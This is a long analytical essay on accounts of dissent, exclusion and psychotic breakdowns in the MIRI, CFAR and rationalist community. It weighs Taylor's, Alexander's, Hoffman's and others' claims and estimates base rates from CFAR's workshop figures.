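In *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021), a December follow-up to her October 2021 post, Taylor wrote that the post had a score above +200 before Scott Alexander commented on it. By the time of the follow-up, the post had fallen to +61 and his comment had reached +382. Alexander, a psychiatrist, had written that she left out the influence of Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI, whom he blamed for her breakdown. Yudkowsky was among those who called the omission large enough to be misleading. Taylor denies that Vassar was the main cause, and she took the votes to mean that readers thought the comment discredited her.

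A vote total doesn't show how many people voted or why. If every vote counted equally, a fall of 139 points could mean that 139 new readers voted against the post, or that about 70 early supporters changed an upvote to a downvote, since each change moves the total by two. With weighted votes, even fewer people could have caused the fall. Some may have thought Taylor's account was wrong, and others may have thought it was accurate but unfairly left Vassar out. The votes show that she lost standing with this audience, but not whether her description of MIRI was true.

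Others objected to Taylor's timing. Zoe Curzi had published her essay about Leverage shortly before, and a close friend of Curzi's accused Taylor of drawing attention away from it and diminishing what Curzi had been through. The friend found the individual sentences in Taylor's post reasonable but felt that, as a whole, it kept encouraging readers to believe something terrible. The post already had more than three times as many comments as Curzi's. Someone else reported that the new argument had distracted a couple of people who had been thinking of writing about Leverage, so the attention Taylor received may have kept other critics from being heard.

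The discussion also included long replies from people who worked at the organisations she criticised. A commenter who had worked for both CFAR and MIRI, though never as core staff, wrote that many of their employees were attempting "collaborative truth-seeking" in the comments, whereas people from Leverage had only tried to manage their reputation. The commenter thought this difference was revealing in itself. The commenter was close friends with about half of CFAR's staff, and another reader pointed out that far more people had dealt with CFAR than with Leverage and so had something to say about it.

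One of the most detailed replies came from someone who worked at CFAR from 2016 to 2020 and was answering a pseudonymous list of accusations. This person called several of the accusations flatly false and said that others distorted real events, but also admitted having been too willing at first to defer to Anna Salamon. At her suggestion, the writer might make big changes of direction without understanding why. The writer did not feel badly harmed by this and thought it common among young people with impressive role models. Even replies that concede something can be daunting for a former employee who faces a dozen of them alone.

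Taylor's answer to Alexander reached fewer people than his comment did. A later listing shows her follow-up with 35 points. In 2026 his comment still appeared first below *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, so new readers see his objection right after her post.

### Ben Hoffman and the missing cakes

In the same post, Taylor writes that people thought Ben Hoffman was crazy because of his criticisms of effective altruism. She doesn't name anyone who said so. She was afraid of getting the same reputation, and noticed more people using the word "crazy" as she and her friends began to suggest that something was badly wrong with their social circle.

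The criticisms were fairly conventional in form. In *Drowning children are rare*, Hoffman questioned the claim that a donor can save a life for a few thousand dollars. About 10 million people a year die of infectious disease, malnutrition and complications of birth. At $5,000 each, preventing one year's deaths would cost $50 billion, which the Gates Foundation alone could afford. Since the deaths continue, Hoffman argued, either large donors are holding back or the advertised price applies to far fewer lives than people assume.

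A later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Money can't buy the smile on a child's face*, summarised Hoffman's case and largely agreed with it. Commenters on LessWrong, where the essay also appeared, disputed Hoffman's account of the charity evaluator GiveWell and its main funder. One argued that ordinary mistakes and sensible priorities explained their decisions, without any need to assume "systematic self-delusion". A reader elsewhere thought Hoffman's comparison with a Ponzi scheme was too charged for a productive conversation. These readers thought he was wrong or tactless, and they answered his arguments.

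By 2025 his own complaint was that people ignored him. LessWrong's moderators were considering a ban on Said Achmiz, a user known for demanding definitions and examples. Hoffman (2025), in *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?*, agreed that Achmiz was rude and annoying but called the ban stupid, because the site had much bigger problems. (The cakes come from Achmiz's demand that people who praise a method show what it has produced.) Hoffman listed three occasions on which he thought a community devoted to reason should have stopped and reconsidered everything:

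- Leading members had, in his view, endorsed bad reasoning about words and categories in a dispute over gender.
- Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post and the rise of OpenAI showed that the political strategy of AI safety had failed, along with the "culture of silencing" that Taylor had described.
- Effective altruists went on quoting cost-effectiveness figures as if they were literally true.

Only the second concerns AI. Without denying the danger, Hoffman argued that a movement meant to prevent disaster had helped create OpenAI, which Yudkowsky himself considers catastrophic, and that nobody had properly examined why.

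Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he agreed with the first and third complaints. He said he had spent many hundreds of hours, perhaps over a thousand, reviewing what had gone wrong or calling for others to do so. He found it odd that Hoffman accused people of ignoring his work when Hoffman seemed not to have read theirs. Hoffman answered that Habryka kept writing as though Hoffman's explanations didn't exist, which he called "lame, boring, and dishonest". Habryka said that he liked Hoffman's essays and respected him as a thinker, but did not owe him a response to them in everything he wrote. Each felt the other had not listened, so it is hard to treat this as a penalty one side imposed on the other.

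Hoffman's other, more concrete example concerns a weekend CFAR held to review its own failures. Someone who attended told him that he had not been invited because he was "not a STEM person", though he has a master's degree in mathematics and statistics and had programmed professionally for five years. Another attendee, who had no part in choosing the guests, guessed that Hoffman was left out simply because he hadn't worked at CFAR, as all but one of the attendees had. Hoffman replied that he knew of at least three who hadn't, and that he had once taught at a CFAR workshop as a guest. None of the people who chose the guests joined the discussion. If the organisers did leave him out for his opinions, they excluded one of CFAR's most persistent critics from an event where criticism would have been especially useful.

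The moderators announced the ban on Achmiz on 22 August 2025. It isn't a clear case of silencing. In 2018, when Hoffman was quarrelling with Achmiz, Habryka privately agreed with Hoffman that Achmiz was rude, and Hoffman decided to delete any comment by Achmiz that annoyed him.

### Friends

The clearest account of a lost friendship comes from a commenter on Taylor's post, who had once broken a promise of privacy to ask an outsider whether what they had heard about Leverage was normal. The commenter told their friend soon afterwards, and the friendship ended for good. The friend said that the disclosure had been traumatic and had damaged relationships with other people at Leverage. The commenter would do the same again, but for a long time only hinted at the story in public, partly to avoid drowning out the friend's side. Breaking a confidence would strain most friendships, but this promise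 covered the whole organisation, so nobody could check their impressions with an outsider without betraying someone.

Hoffman reports an attempt to turn friends against him. According to an account published by Zvi Mowshowitz, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, later convicted of fraud, asked friends of Hoffman's to publicly dissociate themselves from him because he had criticized effective altruism. Hoffman doesn't say that any did. He complains that people responded to the story by disowning Bankman-Fried but still didn't engage with the criticisms. One participant in the 2025 discussion thought it reasonable for Yudkowsky not to feel responsible for Bankman-Fried, who had come from a part of effective altruism that owed Yudkowsky little.

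Taylor felt pressure particularly over her relationship with Vassar, whom she found more helpful than anyone else in 2017 because he criticised the ideas of the institution she worked for. In *Occupational Infohazards* she writes that Soares was unhappy about Vassar distracting "his" employees, and that Salamon, who had objected to Vassar's comments on the community's leaders, once jokingly called Vassar "the devil". Taylor took this as a threat to her contact with someone outside the organisation's way of thinking. Soares replied that he had been talking about somebody else, and Taylor added a correction that she no longer remembered who had told her it was Vassar. She kept talking to Vassar. She also writes that she met many of her current friends through LessWrong, MIRI and the Berkeley community, so she still had many of those friendships four years after leaving.

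### Jobs and money

Taylor describes a former CFAR employee who, she believed, had been scapegoated and lost his job after failing to win over the dominant group of colleagues. He was distrustful and seemed traumatised when she spoke to him. She later added that she had inferred the scapegoating because the public explanation sounded suspicious, and that someone at CFAR said the employee was already distrustful when he started there. She doesn't say what the conflict was about.

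Another commenter on her post wrote that a few closely connected groups had a near monopoly on funding for unusual work against existential risk, so people who took the danger very seriously might accept the official story "for fear of getting blacklisted". The commenter had had experiences like Taylor's but remained generally optimistic about the people at MIRI and CFAR. The comment gave no example of anyone losing a grant. The claim is plausible without one, because people can censor themselves over a blacklist that doesn't exist, but readers can't tell whether the fear was justified.

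In the one well-documented case of an employer withdrawing a job offer over someone's opinions, the opinions were political. Ngo writes in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* (2026) that Resolution, an organisation working on AI alignment, offered him a research post and then withdrew it because it was worried about his social media posts and a reading course he had designed, which covered subjects such as race and IQ. By his account, one of the people involved feared that academics new to the field might refuse to join, and this person said he would have done the same over equivalent left-wing views. A commenter who found some of Ngo's attitudes distasteful thought Resolution was right to worry. Ngo disagreed with the decision and warned that such decisions make honesty riskier for researchers who are younger and less wealthy than he is.

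Ngo had also disagreed with Resolution about AI. During the interviews he gave its staff a document arguing against one of their main plans, to automate alignment research, which he feared would also speed up AI in general. They still offered him the job in 2026, but he lost it because of his politics.

### Self-doubt and years of silence

Taylor lost, among other things, confidence in her own mind. She recalls Soares telling her that the pieces needed to build human-level AI were probably already known and that someone only had to put them together. He would not explain how, because that would be dangerous, but he encouraged her to work it out and said she could. She had a master's degree from Stanford, where she had studied machine learning, and thought the task was absurdly far beyond her. She came to believe that MIRI wanted her to pretend to have dangerous knowledge as "the price of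 admission to an inner ring".

Soares replied that he had not meant to say the pieces probably already existed, and that he had not expected either of them to produce a working design. Several readers assumed he had wanted a design that would fail in an instructive way. Taylor still thinks her interpretation was the natural one. If she is right, this is the closest any of these accounts comes to showing that belonging depended on a belief about AI. But she inferred that condition herself, and doesn't report anyone stating it or excluding her for failing to meet it.

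More generally, she objects that nobody could check what they were being asked to believe. She argues that MIRI made extraordinary claims about its importance, then withheld as dangerous both the evidence for those claims and the evidence that secrecy was necessary. She points out that people can prove they have secret knowledge without revealing it, as mathematicians did in the 15th and 16th centuries when they used secret methods to win public contests. Soares and others, she says, never used secret knowledge to win a bet or an argument. In 2020 MIRI announced that the research it had begun in 2017 had made limited progress. That result supports her doubts about the research, though promising ideas can also fail.

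At the time she was "seriously confused" about whether she was unusually crazy or in the wrong. Another LessWrong user says a lasting disagreement with rationalists about something basic made them ask whether they or everyone else had gone mad. Disagreeing with a random set of University of Chicago graduates would not have had this effect. The user eventually decided that the mistake had been to confuse the community with the skill of reasoning well. People who join a group because they admire its judgement are especially exposed to this kind of doubt, even if the group does nothing to cause it.

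Taylor waited four years to write about MIRI. Nobody there pressed her to sign a non-disclosure agreement, although she says the institute had pressed members to do so years earlier, during a legal dispute. She writes that executives discouraged her from revealing anything that might harm the "brand" of MIRI or CFAR, and that she felt guilty about writing even mild criticism. When she told an acquaintance that she might go public, the acquaintance suggested she talk to Chelsea Manning, who went to prison for leaking American military secrets. Taylor now considers some of her fears at the time paranoid. She also remembers that leaders feared blame and their critics feared retaliation.

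Taylor finally wrote because LessWrong's readers had received Curzi's essay well. The community's reaction to Taylor may have discouraged anyone who was still deciding whether to write. Still, she doesn't regret choosing MIRI over Google or a university, and she doubts that either would have been better for her.

### Michael Smith on fear as an addiction

Some former insiders accept that AI is dangerous but came to distrust the way people around them felt about it. Michael "Val" Smith, who had hoped that CFAR would favour no particular cause, helped found it in 2012 and left in 2018. He writes on LessWrong as Valentine, and says in his profile there that he realised in 2020 that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug", and that he did his best to stop at once.

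In November 2022 he published *Here's the exit*, which told readers that many of them were doing the same. He argued that terror about AI distracts people from an older emotional pain, much as drink distracts an alcoholic, and that talking about the terror with others who share it keeps it going. To become "sober", in his view, a person has to face the original pain.

The post drew 178 comments, many of them critical. One reader would have welcomed the claim that some people's fear works this way, but objected that Smith wrote as if everyone's did. Two others said their own experience was nothing like it and they still expected AI to wipe out humanity. Another thought people could do good work on AI while gradually coming to terms with their fear, without having to choose between staying in the game and leaving it. Someone else complained that the argument would work against any strong interest,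 including support for a baseball team, and that readers took it seriously only because they knew Smith. But one commenter, who still thought AI might kill everyone, recognised their former self in his description and said the advice would have made them happier and less likely to do harm.

Smith returned to the subject in June 2025 with *Consider chilling out in 2028*. He said that for about twenty years, people worried about AI had basically tried to frighten others into giving money, recruiting or doing research. He thought this suited a sudden emergency, like a house fire, but not a slow one, in which people wear themselves out long before the end. He had seen the fear used to excuse manipulation and deceit about what projects were for, and admitted that he was not blameless himself. He proposed that the community pause and reconsider in January 2028, rather than immediately, if things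 still felt much as they did in mid-2025, with disaster always seeming imminent.

Habryka objected to the date, writing that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would prove little. Smith answered that he hadn't known this, because nearly everyone he heard from was worried about the next few years. Though a founder of CFAR, he had evidently misjudged what members believed, perhaps because people repeat the most frightening forecasts most often. Other commenters asked why he singled out childhood trauma when many things can distort a forecast. Smith had already conceded that if he was wrong, it might be hard to show. AI has advanced so much since he wrote that January 2028 is unlikely to resemble June 2025. If it doesn't, his deadline will pass without testing his explanation.

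Smith doesn't describe being punished for any of this. *Here's the exit* scored 100, and a post of his from October 2024 scored 378. But he had left his job four years before he published *Here's the exit*, and a co-founder with many friends on the site can risk more than a newcomer.

### People who disagreed and stayed

Other people spoke freely while still employed. In November 2019, when MIRI was keeping much of its research secret, Shlegeris took questions from the public and said he would not clear his answers with anyone else at MIRI. This shows that MIRI trusted at least one employee to speak for himself, though he was also one of its recruiters and broadly agreed with it. The CFAR employee who answered the pseudonymous accusations described the staff as fairly independent people "with different views about x-risk". Taylor's colleague at MIRI remained agnostic about timelines for as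 long as she was there. Habryka, who shares several of Hoffman's complaints and has distanced himself from much of the community because of them, still runs its main website.

These people disagreed about dates, methods or institutions. None of the critics describes anyone, welcomed or driven out, who worked at MIRI or lived in a Berkeley group house and said openly that AI posed no serious danger. Such a case would be a harder test of the community's tolerance for dissent. But few people with that opinion would apply to MIRI, so selection alone could explain their absence.

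One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, which has users in many countries, complained of hostility over AI itself. The writer said that slowing AI development had become a "sacred" value and compared the reactions to a cult's. Someone replied that the comparison was lazy, because anyone can call a group they disagree with a cult. Harsh comments do harm, but far less than losing a home or a salary.

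### Who is missing from the record

People who suffered badly for dissenting rarely write about it. They may fear further harm, want to protect a friend, or prefer not to think about it. People who disagreed and suffered nothing rarely write either, because they have no story to tell. Missing the first group makes dissent look less harmful than it was, and missing the second makes it look more harmful.

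Suppose 1,000 people disagreed with the community about something, and 100 of them suffered serious consequences. Of the other 900, one in fifty wrote about their experience.

| | Accounts of a serious price | Accounts of no serious price | Share reporting a serious price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone writes | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| A grievance moves 1 in 5 of those harmed to write | 20 | 18 | 53% |
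| Fear leaves only 1 in 100 of those harmed willing to write | 1 | 18 | 5% |

A true rate of 10% can look like more than half or like one in twenty, depending on whether anger or fear has more effect on who speaks out. That balance can also change over time. In autumn 2021, after years of silence, several accounts appeared within weeks. Someone who started reading then could easily have concluded that nearly everyone who left was unhappy.

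A third group had doubts but never voiced them. Nobody had any reason to punish these people, so they would not appear even if everyone who was punished wrote honestly about it. Arthur Milchior kept his main objection to himself at a recruiting workshop, and he would have belonged to this group if he had not later written about it.

The replies are also an incomplete record. Current staff have a reason to defend their employer, and former staff who were content have mostly moved on. Even Taylor's former colleague, whose reply was largely favourable to MIRI, asked readers not to use their name, so others who were comfortable at these organisations may have stayed out of the argument to avoid a public quarrel.

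## Whether the community's pressures caused mental breakdowns

Taylor's most serious charge is that working at MIRI contributed to the psychotic episode she had in autumn 2017. Someone in psychosis can no longer tell what is real, and may see things that aren't there or hold beliefs that no evidence will change. She knew of others around her who had fallen ill, and thought some of the same pressures had affected them. Scott Alexander mostly blamed Michael Vassar, one of MIRI's critics.

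### What happened to Taylor

Taylor left MIRI in June 2017. Three or four months later, according to *Occupational Infohazards*, she took a psychedelic drug in Berkeley, hoping it would help her fix several deep problems at once. She lost three nights of sleep and began to hallucinate. Friends looked after her at home for about a week. She then spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two weeks in a halfway house, and was severely depressed for months afterward.

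While she was ill, she believed she was evil and had damaged the world with her mind. She thinks this grew out of her job. MIRI expected her to think about AI strategy, including unlikely scenarios in which a machine causes suffering on an enormous scale. Colleagues had also urged her to consider that a blog post about AI forecasts might help destroy the world. After more than a year of this, she argues, it was not surprising that she came to believe even subtle movements of her mind could help destroy it.

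She doesn't think frightening ideas were enough to make her ill. In her view, the main problem was that she mostly couldn't talk about them, because of MIRI's secrecy and because she feared people would call her crazy and push her aside. The best example she can give of MIRI's leaders looking after her state of mind is that they referred her to Anna Salamon for advice on keeping secrets. She didn't take up the offer because she didn't trust Salamon to put her interests first.

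Her account explains the form her delusions took, but not necessarily why she became psychotic. People build delusions out of whatever is already on their minds, so a priest might fear the devil and a soldier might fear spies. One reader objected that very few people who hear about such AI scenarios come to fear that they will personally bring them about, and that the argument was missing some steps. Drugs and lack of sleep are more immediate explanations, since both can set off psychosis. But fear can keep people awake, and Taylor took the drug partly to deal with problems she already had, so her job could have contributed even though she had left it months before.

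*My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* mentions at least three people besides its author, all from the organisations' immediate social circle, who had spent time in psychiatric hospitals. At least one had worked at MIRI for a significant time. In another case, a man who had attended several CFAR events became paranoid, attacked a mental health worker and went to jail.

### Alexander's explanation and the replies

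Alexander wrote that most, and perhaps all, of these people had been involved with Vassar's circle or with the Zizians, a breakaway group hostile to MIRI and CFAR. In his account, Vassar taught that ordinary society was corrupt and that people needed to free themselves through difficult conversations and sometimes psychedelics. Alexander said this made them paranoid about MIRI and CFAR, and that some became psychotic. He admitted that he had no hard evidence for all of this and that as a psychiatrist he was biased. He also thought Vassar was sincere and had not meant to harm anyone.

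Taylor answered him point by point in *Occupational Infohazards*, partly by drawing on what other people had said.

| Alexander's claim | Reply |
|---|---|
| Vassar persuaded people to take a lot of drugs | Taylor had used psychedelics before she talked with him much; another woman said he had encouraged her to take fewer drugs |
| He made people paranoid about MIRI and CFAR | Taylor already felt that people there were acting harmfully, and was relieved to discuss it |
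| His circle mostly saw borderline psychosis as a success | After Taylor's breakdown he wrote to a friend, "We really don't want this happening so frequently" |
| His circle discouraged treatment | Friends who were in touch with him decided to send Taylor to a psychiatric hospital |
| Most of those affected belonged to his circle or the Zizians | At least two former MIRI employees became psychotic without much contact with Vassar or the Zizians' leader |

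Not all of these replies clear Vassar. Taylor confirms that he thought psychedelics could help people see through deception. He also talked to her for less than an hour while she was ill and suggested a medicine to help her sleep, which made her psychosis worse. She considers the suggestion a reasonable guess, though one whose effect he might have foreseen if he had thought more carefully. She estimates, with great uncertainty, that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky each contributed more to her illness than Vassar did, but that the structure of the situation mattered more than any individual. She is well placed to describe what she was thinking about in 2017, but her estimate also depends on what would have happened if one of these people had been absent, which she is not well placed to judge.

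The friend who received Vassar's message was Zack Davis, who had a psychotic episode of his own in February 2017. In a reply beneath *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Davis wrote that Vassar had nothing to do with causing it. Vassar had recommended cannabis and psilocybin, but Davis had always refused because of his psychiatric history. He suspected that any link between knowing Vassar and becoming ill was mostly due to selection, since Vassar had told him that he sought out people who scored high on the personality trait psychoticism. If so, Vassar's friends would have had more breakdowns than average even if he had no effect on them. Alexander disagreed that the association had been harmless for Davis, and said that in 2019 he had asked Vassar's circle to leave Davis alone for a while.

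Another man thought his fixation on Vassar had helped bring on his breakdown, but he didn't blame Vassar directly. He had rarely spoken to Vassar and knew his ideas mostly through others. He also mentioned physical and mental stress, and the strain of concluding that everyone he cared about would die in an apocalypse. His account comes closest of these to naming belief in AI risk itself as a cause.

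Alexander later updated his comment after speaking to Vassar, who disagreed with his assessment. The two agreed that a group of related psychoses had occurred around 2017 in one part of the community, which included many transgender women, many mathematically minded people and some people Vassar had influenced. They also agreed that Vassar might not have been central to that part of the community. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with ideas that others then spread. Vassar denied this and promised a fuller explanation.

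This is much weaker than the original claim. Friends can fall ill around the same time because they influence one another, but also because they take the same drugs or became friends through a shared temperament. Taylor also pointed out that some readers who had mocked Leverage Research for believing that people could plant harmful things in one another's minds now thought that Vassar could drive people mad by talking to them, or even by talking to their friends. Alexander agreed that this was awkward, but said he would rather be somewhat inconsistent than force his views into a neat theory too early.

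A commenter who had met Vassar suggested a less mysterious explanation. For many rationalists, doing important work on AI or charity is a core part of who they are, and Vassar argued persuasively that much of this work was no good. A good argument against a cause may badly shake someone who has organised their life around it. On this view, the community's beliefs would have made people vulnerable to a breakdown, even if the argument that triggered it came from one of the community's critics.

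Second-hand reports about Vassar need particular caution. In *The speed of rumor*, a writer describes correcting someone who had heard a version of the story about Vassar and drugs. Vassar had encouraged the writer to take psychedelics, but only at ordinary doses. The writer was "spooked" by how easily people get such damaging details wrong.

### Were there more breakdowns than usual?

A former colleague of Taylor's at MIRI agreed that people around MIRI and CFAR had major mental health problems significantly more often than the general population. Someone else complained that nobody had given the rates for ordinary companies, start-ups, small charities or cults, so there was nothing to compare the cases with.

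One commenter suggested comparing the community with graduate students at top universities, and recalled that 30% to 40% of them had diagnosed depression or anxiety. Another checked the research and found lower figures. A review of 16 studies found significant symptoms of depression in 24% of doctoral students, and nine studies found significant symptoms of anxiety in 17%. These figures came from questionnaires, which identify about twice as many cases of depression as clinical interviews. Halving both gives roughly 12% and 8.5%. The first commenter accepted that the questionnaires overcounted, and now thought the community might be doing a bit worse than graduate students.

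None of this is much evidence about psychosis, which is rare, unlike depression and anxiety. If two groups of 1,000 people each had 120 cases of depression, but one had a single case of psychosis and the other had ten, a survey of depression would find no difference between them. The student figures also count everyone with symptoms at a given time, whereas Taylor counted people who became ill enough to go to hospital. And graduate students are under a lot of stress, so matching their rates would not show that a community was healthy.

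Taylor's own count is hard to interpret because nobody knows how large a group it was drawn from. She mentions at least four people, including herself, who went to hospital, apparently between 2017 and 2019. If one person in a thousand has a first psychotic episode each year, one would expect about four cases in three years among 1,300 people, which is roughly what she reports. Among 150 people, one would expect fewer than one case, so four would be about nine times the expected number. She also described the circle after she knew who had fallen ill, so she may have unintentionally defined it to include them.

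A pseudonymous critic claimed that psychotic episodes had occurred in at least four people who had worked in some capacity with CFAR or MIRI and had not listened to Vassar's views on society. Another person replied that they knew of no past or present CFAR employee who had experienced one. Both could be right if the four worked for MIRI or had only helped at CFAR's events.

### CFAR's figures

Better figures exist for workshops. Salamon wrote in a comment on *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* that about 1,800 people had attended CFAR events of four and a half days or longer. She knew of two who had a full manic or psychotic episode during the event or shortly afterwards. Mania is a state of extreme energy and excitement, often with little sleep and poor judgement. She also knew of one person who had an episode after committing to attend a workshop and cancelled because of it. She counted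 mania and psychosis together because she could usually tell when a psychiatrist would diagnose one of them, but not which.

Whether two is a lot depends on how many episodes would have occurred anyway. Population studies typically find tens of new psychotic illnesses per 100,000 people a year. The rate is higher among young adults, and including mania raises it further, so 100 per 100,000 a year is a reasonable assumption for CFAR's participants. If "shortly afterwards" means within a month of arrival, the expected number of episodes is 1,800 × 100/100,000 × 30/365, or about 0.15. The table shows how this changes with other assumptions.

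| New episodes per 100,000 people a year | Expected within two weeks | Expected within a month |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 300 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

If 0.15 episodes were expected, two would be about thirteen times that number, and the chance of seeing two or more would be 1%. Taken alone, this suggests that the workshops carried some risk.

But these rates are for people who have never been ill before, and both participants may have had earlier episodes. The first, who attended in CFAR's early years, had had a milder psychosis-like episode a couple of years before, after reading the Sequences. The second, who attended around 2018, may previously have had a mild one in response to stress. Suppose 3% of the 1,800 had such a history, and one in five of them has another episode in any given year. They would add about 0.9 expected episodes within a month, bringing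 the total to just over one. The chance of two or more would then be about 28%, which is unremarkable. Nobody knows the real percentages, and whether two episodes are alarming depends on them.

Salamon's third case, in which the episode came before the workshop, allows a rough comparison with similar people who had not yet attended. She doesn't give the average wait between acceptance and the workshop. If it was two months, there was one episode in the two months before a workshop and two in the month after it began, a fourfold increase in the monthly rate. But if the workshop had no effect and three episodes fell at random across the three months, at least two would fall in the last month about a quarter of the time.

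Some cases may also be missing, because people may have cancelled without giving a reason or become ill at home without telling CFAR. But Salamon was more likely than most to hear about such cases. In *Adele Lopez's Shortform*, she recalls trying to track mental health crises in the wider community and find people who could help. She mostly stopped around 2018, partly because of a conflict with Vassar, so later crises may be less well known.

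In the second case, the person took cannabis during an exercise in which participants try things outside their comfort zone. Another participant had supplied it without the staff's knowledge. The cannabis seemed to set off the episode, but the person might not have tried it without the exercise. CFAR now asks participants not to bring recreational drugs.

Adele Lopez, a LessWrong user, thought the community had been far too relaxed about psychosis among its members. She argued that psychosis is an inability to tell what is real, which rationality is supposed to make people better at, so even a few cases should have made the community stop everything. She knew of one case in her childhood Mormon congregation, while the number among rationalists looked extremely high. Salamon agreed that the community was probably unusually prone to psychosis, and guessed that Mormons were unusually good at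 avoiding it. Salamon had spent about 200 hours trying to understand the problem, and people who ran meditation retreats and other psychological workshops had told her that their events occasionally triggered episodes too. Lopez accepted that CFAR might not be especially bad, but still wanted the community to investigate its cases properly.

### Scrupulosity and other possible causes

Taylor's former colleague saw scrupulosity, a tormenting fear of having done wrong, as common to several of the breakdowns. The colleague wanted MIRI and CFAR to change the incentives behind it as well as teach people about it, and believed that both organisations had unintentionally harmed people by passing on their sincere but unusual view of the world without enough safeguards.

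Belief in AI risk can lead scrupulous people to calculate the harm that their smallest actions might do. Someone who thinks that a careless remark has a one in a billion chance of killing eight billion people would expect it to cause eight deaths on average. Friends can't easily reassure them, because nobody can show that the chance is smaller than one in a billion. Most people would dismiss the calculation, but a conscientious person who has learned to act on the conclusions of arguments may not. One of Brennan's interviewees, who knew the Zizians, said that a story in which every action matters can give people confidence, but is also "a great trigger for becoming obsessed with whether you're a bad person".

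Brennan spoke to several people who blamed beliefs like these more than manipulation by a leader. A former member of Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp, thought the leader's teaching that everyone is secretly selfish had done the most harm, more than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs. The interviewee needed a long time to trust people again. These interviews are good evidence that ideas can hurt people. But the interviewees were describing troubled groups in general, and most were not explaining a psychotic episode. The harmful ideas also differed from group to group, and the one at Black Lotus had nothing to do with AI.

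Introspective techniques could make scrupulosity worse by giving people more faults to find. Brennan writes that some people who can't contribute to AI safety because of trauma, depression or procrastination spend hours in tense conversations about their own psychology, hoping to fix themselves. Salamon suspects that mania and psychosis often occur when a mind tries to reorganise itself, which would explain why meditation, sudden life changes and psychedelics can all bring them on. She says there are other factors she doesn't understand.

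People who are isolated have fewer others around to notice that something is wrong. Taylor thinks Leverage handled strange experiences better than the community around MIRI, because its members could discuss them openly instead of facing them alone. Alexander thought this was dangerous, because someone who starts to talk about demons may be psychotic and need urgent treatment, and agreeing with them would not help. Both could be partly right, since friends can listen to someone without endorsing their delusions and still call a doctor.

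The community also attracted people who were already in difficulty. Brennan writes that the Sequences seem to promise readers a way to solve all their problems and join a small elite that shapes the future, which appeals most to people with serious problems. This would lead to more breakdowns than average even if the community did nothing wrong. It would also make any real pressure more dangerous, because more of the people under it would be close to breaking down. One interviewee doubted that rationalists were any more dysfunctional than other people, and thought their troubles were just more interesting to talk about.

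Taylor was exposed to nearly all of these possible causes within a few months, so her case can't show which mattered most. There is fairly good evidence that drugs and lost sleep were immediate triggers. Secrecy at work and fear about AI plausibly made her more vulnerable, and her former colleague's comments on scrupulosity support this. There is much less reason to think that anyone at MIRI tried to make her ill, or that a typical person who believed in AI risk was in similar danger.

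### The Zizians

The Zizians are a loose group of vegan anarchists who formed around Ziz LaSota, a blogger who had once moved in rationalist circles. Reporters link the group to six deaths. In November 2026, LaSota was preparing to represent herself against federal gun charges (Fenton 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*). Teresa Youngblut could face the death penalty over the shooting of a US Border Patrol agent in Vermont in January 2025. *'If you can't do it, I'll do it'* (Keays 2026) reports that her case had its first hearing in more than a year in September, and that her lawyers dispute the police account of the shooting. In June, Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents in 2022. They don't believe she acted alone (Ramer, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*).

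The Zizians had broken with the organisations whose influence is in dispute. In 2019 LaSota and some friends wore masks and handed out pamphlets against MIRI and CFAR at a CFAR event, where police arrested them. They were not trying to keep jobs at MIRI or rooms in a Berkeley group house by agreeing with people there. Taylor, who also once tried to form her own group in opposition to CFAR, thinks LaSota's group attracted unusually scrupulous people and did nothing to ease their scruples. A small, self-selected group that cut itself off can't be typical of the thousands of people who read LessWrong or attended a workshop.

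The Zizians took some of their ideas from the community. Brennan's interviewees believed the violence came from an obscure version of decision theory (the study of how to make choices) under which one should always escalate when threatened. The group has no former members who could confirm this, and Brennan calls any account of its inner life speculative. Many rationalists study decision theory and are no more violent than anyone else. If the interviewees are right, the Zizians show what can happen when a few isolated people act on a bad argument without anyone around to talk them out of it.
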